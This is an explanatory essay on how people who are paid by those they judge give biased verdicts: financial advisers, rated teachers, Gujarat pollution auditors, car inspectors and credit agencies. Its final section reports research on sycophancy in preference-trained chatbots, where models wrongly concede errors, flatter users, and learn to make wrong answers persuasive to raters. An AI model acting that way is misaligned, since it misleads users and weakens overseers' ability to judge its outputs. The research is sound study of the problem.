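Advisers may also talk themselves into believing in the product that pays them more. Suppose two advisers must each recommend one of two investments to a client, and each earns a bonus for recommending a particular one. The first adviser learns about the bonus before examining the investments. The second learns about it only after examining them and forming a view.

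The second adviser's recommendation would probably be less biased, even though both are offered the same bonus when they recommend an investment. The first can give extra weight to the advantages of the investment that pays him more and end up sincerely preferring it. If the second has already decided that the other investment is better, he would have to go against his own judgement to earn the bonus, which he may find harder.

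Insurance agents know their commissions before the customer arrives, so a firm could not simply have them decide which products suit the customer before they learn the commissions. It could instead give that decision to an employee who does not know the commissions. Customers can similarly withhold their own opinions at first, by describing what they need and asking for a recommendation before they mention what a friend has told them.

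## University teachers rated by students

Audits of financial sellers depend on the researchers' view of what counts as good advice. University teaching is only loosely a form of advice, but it allows a more direct test. Some universities assign students to teachers at random and then require them all to take the same later courses, so researchers can compare a teacher's ratings with how the students later perform. Universities usually collect these ratings by questionnaire in the last weeks of a course, and many use them to decide whom to hire and promote.

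### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied the US Air Force Academy. Its students take about 30 compulsory courses and cannot choose their teachers, because the registrar assigns them at random to classes of about 20. In introductory calculus, all students follow the same syllabus and take the same exams. The teachers divide the marking by question, so one teacher marks question 1 for every student. A lenient teacher therefore can do little to raise his own students' marks.

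Carrell and West estimated a teacher's effect on the current course by comparing the calculus marks of the teacher's students with those of other teachers' students, adjusting for earlier test scores and other differences. A single class may do well by luck, so they looked for differences in marks that recurred across a teacher's classes. They estimated the teacher's effect on later courses in the same way, using former students' marks in the compulsory mathematics, physics and engineering courses that build on calculus.

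Suppose a teacher's students average 79 in calculus and 77 in later courses, while similar students with other teachers average 78 in both. The teacher's effect is +1 on calculus and −1 on later courses. To check the method, the researchers tested whether students' later teachers appeared to affect the calculus marks the students already had. They found no such effect, as expected if students were assigned to teachers at random.

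Teachers with higher ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus but worse in later courses. The correlation between a teacher's ratings and their effect on students' results was 0.36 for calculus and −0.31 for later courses, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The teacher who ranked last for results in later courses ranked sixth for ratings and seventh for calculus results. Students whose teachers had more than three years' experience did worse in calculus than other students, but better in later courses.

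The effects on any one student were small. A teacher one standard deviation above average (better than about 84 per cent of colleagues) raised marks by about half a mark out of 100, whether in calculus or in later courses. The negative result for ratings comes only from calculus. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered all subjects, Carrell and West made the milder claim that ratings were poor predictors of later achievement.

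### Compulsory courses at Bocconi

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi, a private university in Milan. They followed 1,206 students who entered in 1998 to study management, economics or law. The university randomly assigned them to a new class for each compulsory course. All classes in a course covered the same material, and students in the same degree programme sat the same exam. The researchers measured teaching effectiveness in each of 230 classes by its students' grades in the other compulsory courses they took from that term onwards. They adjusted for class size, the students' abilities, lecture times and other differences.

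| | Air Force Academy | Bocconi |
|---|---|---|
| Courses | Introductory calculus | Compulsory courses in several subjects |
| Who marked the exam | All the course's teachers together | Usually the student's own teacher |
| Gain in later marks from a teacher one standard deviation better | About 0.5 out of 100 | About 0.3 out of 30 |
| Ratings and current results | Higher ratings, better results | Higher ratings, better results |
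| Ratings and later results | Higher ratings, worse results | Higher ratings, worse results |

Having the best teacher in a course instead of the worst raised a student's later grades by about 0.8 marks out of 30. Braga and colleagues used the link between grades and starting pay to estimate that this increase was worth about 14 euros a month, or 1.4 per cent of pay.

More effective teachers received lower ratings. A teacher one standard deviation more effective than a colleague with a middling rating could expect to be rated below 69 per cent of teachers. The published version (Braga et al., 2014) also reports a negative relationship.

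The positive relationship between ratings and current grades is harder to interpret at Bocconi, because teachers who mark their own students can grade generously. Students filled in the questionnaires before the exam, but they may already have known which teachers were lenient.

### Why students might prefer less useful teaching

Students may mark down teachers who make them work hard. In Braga and colleagues' model of this, a teacher can teach for understanding, which requires effort from students, or drill them for the exam, which requires none. Each student then rates the teacher by how satisfied they are:

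satisfaction = grade − effort² / (2 × ability)

Weaker students find the same effort more unpleasant. Suppose drilling gets everyone 23 marks out of 30. With a demanding teacher, an able student works hard and gets 30, but the effort feels like losing 6 marks, which leaves a satisfaction of 24. A weaker student does less work and gets 26, but the effort feels like losing 4 marks, which leaves a satisfaction of 22. Both students get better grades from the demanding teacher, but the weaker one would have been happier with drilling.

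If this is right, able students' ratings should reflect effectiveness better. At Bocconi, the negative relationship was only about a quarter as strong in the classes with the most high-scoring students as in the whole sample. But able students may simply be better at judging what will be useful later. Ratings were also lower on cold or rainy days, even though the questionnaire asked about the whole course, which suggests that they partly reflect students' mood.

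Students may also be rating the only part of teaching they can judge. A calculus student can tell whether the lectures are clear and the practice questions are getting easier, but not whether the course will help with aeronautics two years later. In this respect, teaching resembles a credence good.

Preparing students well for an exam may also differ from preparing them well for later study. The Air Force teachers saw the exam in advance and could choose how much time to spend on the material it covered. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced teachers kept closely to that material, while more experienced teachers covered more and gave students a deeper understanding. If so, students could have preferred the exam-focused teachers without disliking hard work.

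The later results might also be misleading. Students who learned little calculus from a poor teacher might work harder afterwards to catch up. Their later marks would then make the teacher look effective, even though the low ratings they gave were fair. Braga and colleagues tested for this by adjusting for students' earlier grades, which made little difference to their estimates. This is evidence against the explanation, but students who felt badly taught might have worked harder even if their grades were good.

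Neither study shows that teachers knowingly gave worse lessons to win approval. Even if none did, a university that promoted the highest-rated teachers would tend to promote those who drill their students.

### Do students learn more from highly rated teachers?

The older evidence for ratings comes from studies that compare teachers of the same course, matching each teacher's rating with their class's results on a common exam. Cohen (1981), in *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, combined the results for 68 courses and found an average correlation of 0.43. He concluded that ratings were a valid measure of teaching, and universities and researchers have often cited his work to defend them.

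*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez, 2017) argues that small studies inflated such averages. Many of the studies compared ten or fewer classes. With ten classes, a correlation must be at least 0.63 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.20 for 100 classes. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to show large correlations even when the true one is near zero. Uttl and colleagues collected 97 studies and corrected for this bias.

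| Studies included | Average correlation | After correction for small studies |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| The 34 that adjusted for students' earlier learning or ability | 0.16 | −0.06 |

The −0.06 is not significantly different from zero. These studies measured learning by results in the current course, and the Air Force study found a positive relationship on that measure. The evidence is mixed on whether ratings reflect what students learn during a course, and it gives little reason to think they reflect what students will be able to use later.

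Defenders of ratings point out that students see far more of a teacher's work than anyone else does. Ratings are also cheap to collect and give students a say. Cohen found larger correlations between ratings and exam scores when an outsider marked the exams, and lenient marking is a hard way to explain that. Even after Uttl and colleagues corrected his data for small studies, a correlation of 0.27 remained, although some of those studies had not adjusted for students' ability. Students can also reliably report whether a teacher turns up, answers questions and explains things clearly. These are good reasons to show teachers their ratings, a use that even critics tend to accept, but weaker reasons to base promotions on them.

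### What happened when Wellesley capped grades

Teachers can also try to please students by giving them high grades. Courses with higher grades tend to get better ratings, but this could be because good teachers both please their students and teach them more. A policy change at Wellesley, a women's college near Boston, helped separate these explanations.

From autumn 2004, Wellesley told teachers to keep the average grade in most introductory and intermediate courses at or below B+ (3.33, where an A is 4). Science, mathematics and economics departments already graded below that, so the cap mainly affected the humanities and other social sciences. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups of departments before and after the change.

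| Outcome in the affected departments | Before the cap | Change relative to other departments |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade, out of 4 | About 3.5 | −0.17 |
| Straight A grades | About 29% | −14 points |
| Average rating of teachers, out of 4 | 3.41 | −0.11 |
| Students who "strongly recommend" the teacher | 61% | −5 points |
| Students who "do not recommend" the teacher | 5% | +2 points |

The fall in ratings after the cap is good evidence that students reward high grades, because the cap was not a response to worse teaching. The evidence is not conclusive, because the mix of students in these departments may have changed, or students may have resented the policy itself. A change in the mix is less likely, since the researchers found no significant change in the test scores of students choosing these courses. The study also does not show that teachers had been raising grades to improve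 their ratings.

A teacher who graded strictly when colleagues did not would probably have lost students as well as approval. Enrolment in the affected courses fell by about 19 per cent relative to other departments, and the number of students majoring in those subjects by about 30 per cent. *Making the (Letter) Grade* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2024) found that students moved towards the sciences and mathematics, where grades were lower, after Wellesley made first-semester courses pass/fail in 2014.

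A grade cap that applies to all teachers limits this competition, but they can still please students in other ways, such as setting less work. Publishing information about grades can make the competition worse. Butcher and colleagues describe how, after Cornell began publishing each course's median grade in 1996, more students chose leniently graded courses and grade inflation accelerated.

### New caps and other remedies

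Grade caps have not always lasted. Princeton once aimed to limit A grades to 35 per cent in each department, but in 2014 its president supported a proposal to drop the targets, saying they were undermining the university's goals, according to Inside Higher Ed.

Harvard's faculty approved a cap on A grades in May 2026. From autumn 2027, most undergraduate courses may give an A to no more than 20 per cent of students plus four (The Harvard Crimson, *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'*, 2026). That allows six A grades in a class of 10 and 24 in a class of 100. In philosophy, the share of students getting an A had risen from 30 per cent in 2015–16 to 66 per cent a decade later (Rinard, *I Voted for the Cap on A’s*, 2026). Harvard's cap does not limit A-minus grades, so it could affect average grades, and perhaps ratings, less than Wellesley's. Yale was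 considering a cap in November 2026 (The College Fix, *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other*, 2026).

Having someone else mark exams would also stop teachers from raising grades to win approval. Teachers of Bocconi's core statistics course commonly swapped exam papers at random, and Braga and colleagues report that average grades rose substantially in the one year without swaps. They also suggest having outside experts assess recordings of lectures, without telling teachers which lectures will count. Giving more weight to able students' ratings might make the scores more accurate, but it would also give teachers a reason to neglect weaker students.

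None of these changes gives students more information about how useful the teaching was. Students fill in the questionnaire before they take the final exam or any later courses that build on the material. Such early ratings can reward a teacher for making the course pleasant or the exam seem manageable, even if students learn less later as a result.

Braga and colleagues therefore propose collecting ratings later, an idea that AI researchers have also applied to training chatbots. A student who has taken a second mathematics course knows more about how well the first course prepared them. But students may forget the teacher, or use a late questionnaire to punish one who gave them a low grade. Neither the Air Force nor the Bocconi study collected delayed ratings, so they cannot show whether students would come to appreciate the more effective teachers.

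## Auditors and inspectors paid by the firms they check

A student who prefers an easy teacher may learn less, but a factory that hires a lenient pollution auditor loses nothing. The factory wants a report that puts it within the legal limits, whether or not the report is true. If the report is false, the auditor misleads the regulator, and the people who live nearby are exposed to polluted air and water.

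This rules out some remedies that might work elsewhere. A patient who learns more about antibiotics may stop asking for them, but a factory can use what it learns about auditors to find a more lenient one. Reformers have therefore tried to stop the customer from choosing and paying the auditor, or have paid someone else to repeat the auditor's work.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards were that an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and that the regulator could strike off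 auditors who filed false reports.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The researchers also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, so some factories may have wanted more than a cheap pass.

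The researchers and the regulator tested a new system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 factories that they identified as subject to audits by private firms in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 factories for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
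- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

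Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system. They did not warn the auditors, and the results did not affect anyone's pay.

### Readings just below the limit

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of factories between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the back-checks.

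The auditors' figures clustered just within the limit, but the back-checks did not. They would have if factories had been aiming for that level to save money on pollution control. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, and an auditor who wanted only to protect a client would have no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier. Many auditors therefore seem to have written down a figure that would pass without attracting attention. This is strong evidence of dishonesty, because even auditors who didn't know the true figure would have known that they hadn't measured it.

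Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day, but the back-checks were unannounced. This may explain some of the gap between the auditors' readings and the back-check readings. It does not easily explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, or why the gap shrank under the new system, where factories still knew the audit date.

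The table covers all the air and water pollutants in the comparison. The shares are approximate and come from the study's regression estimates.

| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Back-checks within the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported 39 per cent of factories as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

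Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new system, so better auditors joining it cannot explain the whole improvement. Comparing the same firms' readings directly with back-checks gives weaker evidence because there were fewer back-checks, and the difference in that comparison could be due to chance.

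### Less pollution from the worst factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL, the researchers' own network, gives the reduction as 28 per cent in its account, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.

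The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. When its own inspectors found a reading between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent for readings more than ten times the limit.

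The size of the average fall depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to believe the high readings, because other samples from the same factories were also far above average. They tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300.

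### Which changes made auditors more accurate

The trial shows only the combined effect of the changes, because every factory under the new system received all of them. The researchers had too few factories to test each change separately, but some of their other results help narrow down which changes mattered.

Accuracy pay cannot explain the whole effect, because auditors under the new system already reported more pollution in the first year, before accuracy pay began. When it began, their reported pollution rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests accuracy pay helped, but the researchers did not randomize its introduction, so another change between the two years could have caused the rise. For example, they also used each auditor's first-year readings to show how the scoring worked, which might have made auditors more careful even without accuracy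 pay.

There is tentative evidence that back-checks by themselves improved accuracy. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at an old-system factory became more accurate at such factories, probably because they realized that the colleges might visit those too.

A higher fee alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could have kept the extra money and still made up the readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra income but continued to report more leniently at old-system factories. The higher fee may still have been necessary, because an auditor cannot do the measurements for less than they cost.

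The trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment and central payment. Both probably also made the back-checks more effective. If factories could still choose their auditors, an audit firm might risk an occasional failed back-check to keep a reputation for leniency. With random assignment but no back-checks, a factory could bribe whichever auditor it got.

An Italian reform comes closer to testing random assignment alone. Mayors used to appoint their towns' auditors, but in 2011 Italy began to assign them at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used the reform's gradual introduction to compare towns before and after the change. Towns with randomly assigned auditors ran better budgets and repaid more debt. The improvement was largest where auditors had been most at risk of serving the mayor's interests, and it was also larger where auditors had more expertise.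 These results are about the towns' finances, so they are only indirect evidence that the audits became more accurate.

### What Gujarat adopted

Gujarat's regulator approved the new system in 2012 but needed permission from the state's High Court, which came in 2015. Since then, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random and factories have paid a fixed fee.

The regulator did not introduce the back-checks. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (3ie, 2019) reports that officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves, without having anyone repeat the measurements at the factories. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie, which funded the trial, suggests the reason could be a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Without back-checks, the regulator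 could not pay auditors for accuracy as the trial had.

No study appears to have measured how accurate the audits became across the state. The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national auditor, later examined 26 audit reports from 2017–18 and 2018–19. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from government inspections and continuous monitors, but does not specify which readings were lower. Pollution varies from day to day, so the mismatches do not prove that auditors were dishonest. CAG criticized the regulator for keeping the reports from the public and concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated". Its sample included refineries and power stations, whereas the trial covered small and medium-sized factories.

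The regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted widely on similar schemes but had not adopted them by 2019. Neither state had a system of private auditors to reform.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors, bar auditors with financial ties to the firm they check, and allow the government to strike off those who falsify data. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not require back-checks. An auditor's tasks under the rules also include audits that the firm itself assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

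Mongabay India's *External auditors to ‘supplement’ monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state regulators were vacant, so the regulators may struggle to check auditors' work or act on it. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of Bihar's regulator, pointed out that auditors can report violations but the authorities have to act on them. The Gujarat trial supports his point, because the factories that cut their pollution were those most likely to face severe penalties.

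### Competition between car inspectors

Random assignment prevents a factory from shopping around for a lenient auditor, but car owners in New York State can choose which private garage carries out the state's emissions test. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete by charging less. Most also repair cars, and a satisfied customer may bring in thousands of dollars of work a year.

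In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other testing stations from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the next year. About 93 per cent of cars passed, and each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly one extra pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. This estimate controls for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood.

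Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities, had no customers to lose, and they did not pass more cars when other stations were nearby. This is evidence against the possibility that stations cluster where cars are more likely to pass for reasons other than competition.

Differences between older and newer cars provide further evidence of cheating. The test reads fault records from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase these records, but the computer then has to repeat a set of self-checks while someone drives the car. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two self-checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one, so erasing the records worked better on older cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. However, older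 cars also fail more often, so competition has more room to affect their results.

Bennett and colleagues argue that new stations lead a "race to the bottom", because each nearby competitor raised new stations' pass rates about four times as much as established stations'. But new stations without competitors were stricter than established ones, with pass rates about one percentage point lower. The average station had 1.6 nearby competitors, and by these estimates a new station would need at least five to be more lenient than an established one.

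Car emissions results can also bunch below a legal limit, as the pollution readings did in Gujarat. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that the number of cars dropped sharply at the emissions level where cars start to fail. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

The effect of competition is much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection companies can operate in each area. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a new company arrived, the existing companies' overall pass rate, which covers both emissions and safety, rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90 per cent to about 95 per cent,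 so the share of cars failing emissions fell by about half.

| | New York | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Tests analyzed | 28 million | More than 15 million |
| Pass rate for emissions before the extra competitor | About 93% | 90% |
| Effect of one more competitor | About 0.09 points | About 5 points |

The increase was largest where one company had previously been the only one in the area. Barahona and colleagues suggest that this explains the small effect in New York, because once car owners can choose among several stations, many stations are already lenient and another makes little difference. When they used the New York method in Santiago, which has many competitors, they also found almost no effect. Chilean companies began passing more cars at least two quarters before a new competitor opened, perhaps to build a reputation for leniency.

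Local air pollution rose by about 20 per cent after a new company arrived. This evidence is weaker, because the government usually added companies where car numbers were growing, which also raises pollution. Road accidents showed no detectable change, perhaps because drivers have more reason to repair faulty brakes than a dirty exhaust, even if the inspector passes both.

Competition in these markets leads to more passes, because that is what customers want. Competition can improve advice when customers want the truth and can recognize it, as when some Indian life insurance agents corrected a rival's bad recommendation. But a car owner who wants a pass has no reason to reward an inspector for correctly failing the car.

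Barahona and colleagues propose that companies should bid for the right to be the only inspector in an area, so that the winner would not lose drivers to a more lenient rival. Drivers would seem to lose little without competition. Inspections took 26 per cent less time after a competitor arrived, but other measures of service did not improve, and less careful testing may explain some of the time saved. A sole inspector could still take bribes, so the government would have to keep checking its work. Alternatively, the government could assign each driver to a station and tax those who switch, which would limit shopping around while keeping several companies in business.

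### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors use the ratings, but the companies that issue the debt often pay for them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. If one agency simply used a more generous method, the gap probably would not grow with the amount of business at stake.

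More competition between rating agencies can make ratings worse when issuers pay for them. Becker and Milbourn, as summarized by Bennett and colleagues, found that the entry of a third bond-rating agency raised ratings and made them less accurate. Issuers could now seek a favourable rating from one more agency. An agency paid by investors would have less reason to compete by being generous, since investors lose money if a rating is too high.

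Some agencies may have been able to produce better ratings than they sold. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of investments made from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. The monitoring team may have had better information, but the result also suggests that the need to win business affected the ratings. Separating the people who judge from the people who sell could help, as it seems to have done for stock analysts.

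American reforms have mostly left issuers to choose and pay the agency. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings in advance. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold payment over a rating it dislikes, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

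## Language models trained on human preferences

A car owner who wants a pass gains nothing from an accurate inspection, but most people who ask a chatbot a question want a correct answer. Preference training should therefore make chatbots more accurate, as long as raters can recognize correct answers and do not mind being contradicted.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, produced some of the first detailed evidence that raters do not always meet those conditions. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained using human feedback. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, the chatbots' accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, even though the user added "but I'm really not sure". When a user replied to its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?",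 Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The chatbots also gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to like it or to have written it.

### What raters reward

To find out whether raters had encouraged this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 choices from Anthropic's training data. In each case a rater had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the choice when the other features were equal:

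P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature in raters' choices. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns the total into a probability. If two answers differ only in a feature with weight 0.24, raters will choose the one with more of it about 56 per cent of the time.

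The strongest features had about that much influence. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of them, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful answers. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices left out of its training data, nearly as many as a large reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data. The 23 features therefore seem to capture most of what such a model can learn about raters' preferences.

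In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta examined three collections of human preferences, including the Anthropic data. They used an AI grader to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable.

| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
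|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Anthropic's raters preferred agreement mainly when the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions, the preference for agreement was much stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Annotators for Community Alignment, who were recruited in five countries to study differences in values, showed almost no preference for agreement. Raters therefore do not simply like flattery, and a developer's choice of raters and questions affects how much the data favor agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own questions.

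Preference data can teach a reward model to favor agreeing with users who are wrong, even if raters prefer agreement only when it is warranted. If most users in the data are right, the model may learn to score agreement highly in general.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and tested whether human raters and a reward model rated sycophantic answers that persuasively endorsed each one above answers that corrected it. The reward model, which Anthropic used to train Claude 2, scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time.

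An explanation therefore restored much of the approval that a correction lost, just as the doctors at Included Health kept high ratings while refusing antibiotics. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access and had to judge from the answers alone. They were not the people who held the misconceptions, so hurt pride is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

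These percentages overstate how often raters would choose an ordinary sycophantic answer, because the researchers had a model write 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best. The test measures how often raters choose a very persuasive wrong answer, and preference training may push models towards such answers.

### How training amplifies a preference

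Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. Before training, a model gives each possible answer to a question some probability. Training looks for new probabilities that earn a high average score from the reward model without moving too far from the old ones. The ideal solution is:

new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here r is the answer's score, and β is the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the model's old answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for an answer that corrects it. The change in how often the model agrees is then:

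change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Training increases sycophancy when the covariance, Cov, is positive. This happens if, among the answers the model was already likely to give, agreeing ones tend to have larger values of e^(βr) than correcting ones.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 40 per cent of the time. Each answer that agrees scores 1, each correction scores 0.5, and the pressure is 2.

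| | Agreeing answers | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 40% | 60% |
| Score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight, e^(2 × score) | 7.39 | 2.72 |
| Probability × weight | 2.96 | 1.63 |
| Probability after training | 64% | 36% |

Z is 2.96 + 1.63 = 4.59. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × (7.39 − 2.72) ≈ 1.12, and dividing it by Z gives a rise of about 24 percentage points.

A weak preference for agreement among raters is enough to produce this result. In the example, the reward gap (the average score of agreeing answers minus that of corrections) is 0.5. Under the usual method of fitting reward models, raters would produce a gap of that size by choosing the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time. Doubling the pressure to 4 would raise agreement to 83 per cent, even if raters' preferences stayed the same.

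The same pressure can reduce sycophancy. If corrections scored 1 and agreeing answers 0.5, agreement in the example would fall from 40 to about 20 per cent. The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it agreed with the false belief 1 per cent of the time, the original scores would raise that to only 2.7 per cent, because training would have few agreeing answers to amplify.

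The average scores reliably predict whether agreement will rise or fall only when the pressure is light. Under heavy pressure, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, and a pressure of 0.5 raises agreement from 40 to 45 per cent. But a pressure of 2 cuts it to 11 per cent, because the model learns to give the rare, high-scoring corrections.

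Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user, using questions in which a user suggested an answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and the reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The share was similar for reward models of quite different sizes, though all of them were small by commercial standards.

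The researchers then optimized for the score by having another model write several answers to each question and keeping the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on prompts where correction had scored higher. The reward gap predicted both changes, which is good evidence for the mechanism.

The estimate of 30 to 40 per cent is less secure. The researchers instructed the model to support the user in one set of answers and to put accuracy first in the other, so the sets may also have differed in tone. If so, a reward model that scored answers higher just for an encouraging tone would have appeared to favour agreement. In at least one prompt, which asked about the model's favourite colour, agreeing with the user would have done little harm.

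The theory also helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects when they optimized against Claude 2's reward model. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made the model less likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to their tastes. The two procedures used different questions and applied optimization pressure differently, which could be why their effects differed.

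The reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to its input. They also compared the ordinary reward model, without this request, with a perfect judge that always preferred the truth. Each chose the best of 4,096 answers to the hardest misconceptions, written by a model instructed to be sycophantic. About 25 per cent of the perfect judge's choices were still sycophantic, compared with about 75 per cent of the ordinary reward model's. The answering model had therefore produced many truthful answers that the ordinary reward model did not select.

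### Whether training makes errors harder to spot

A model could also earn approval by making its wrong answers more convincing, including to people who want the right one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Human raters, who could consult the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Raters earned more for correct judgements, so they had no reason to reward a pleasing answer they recognized as wrong.

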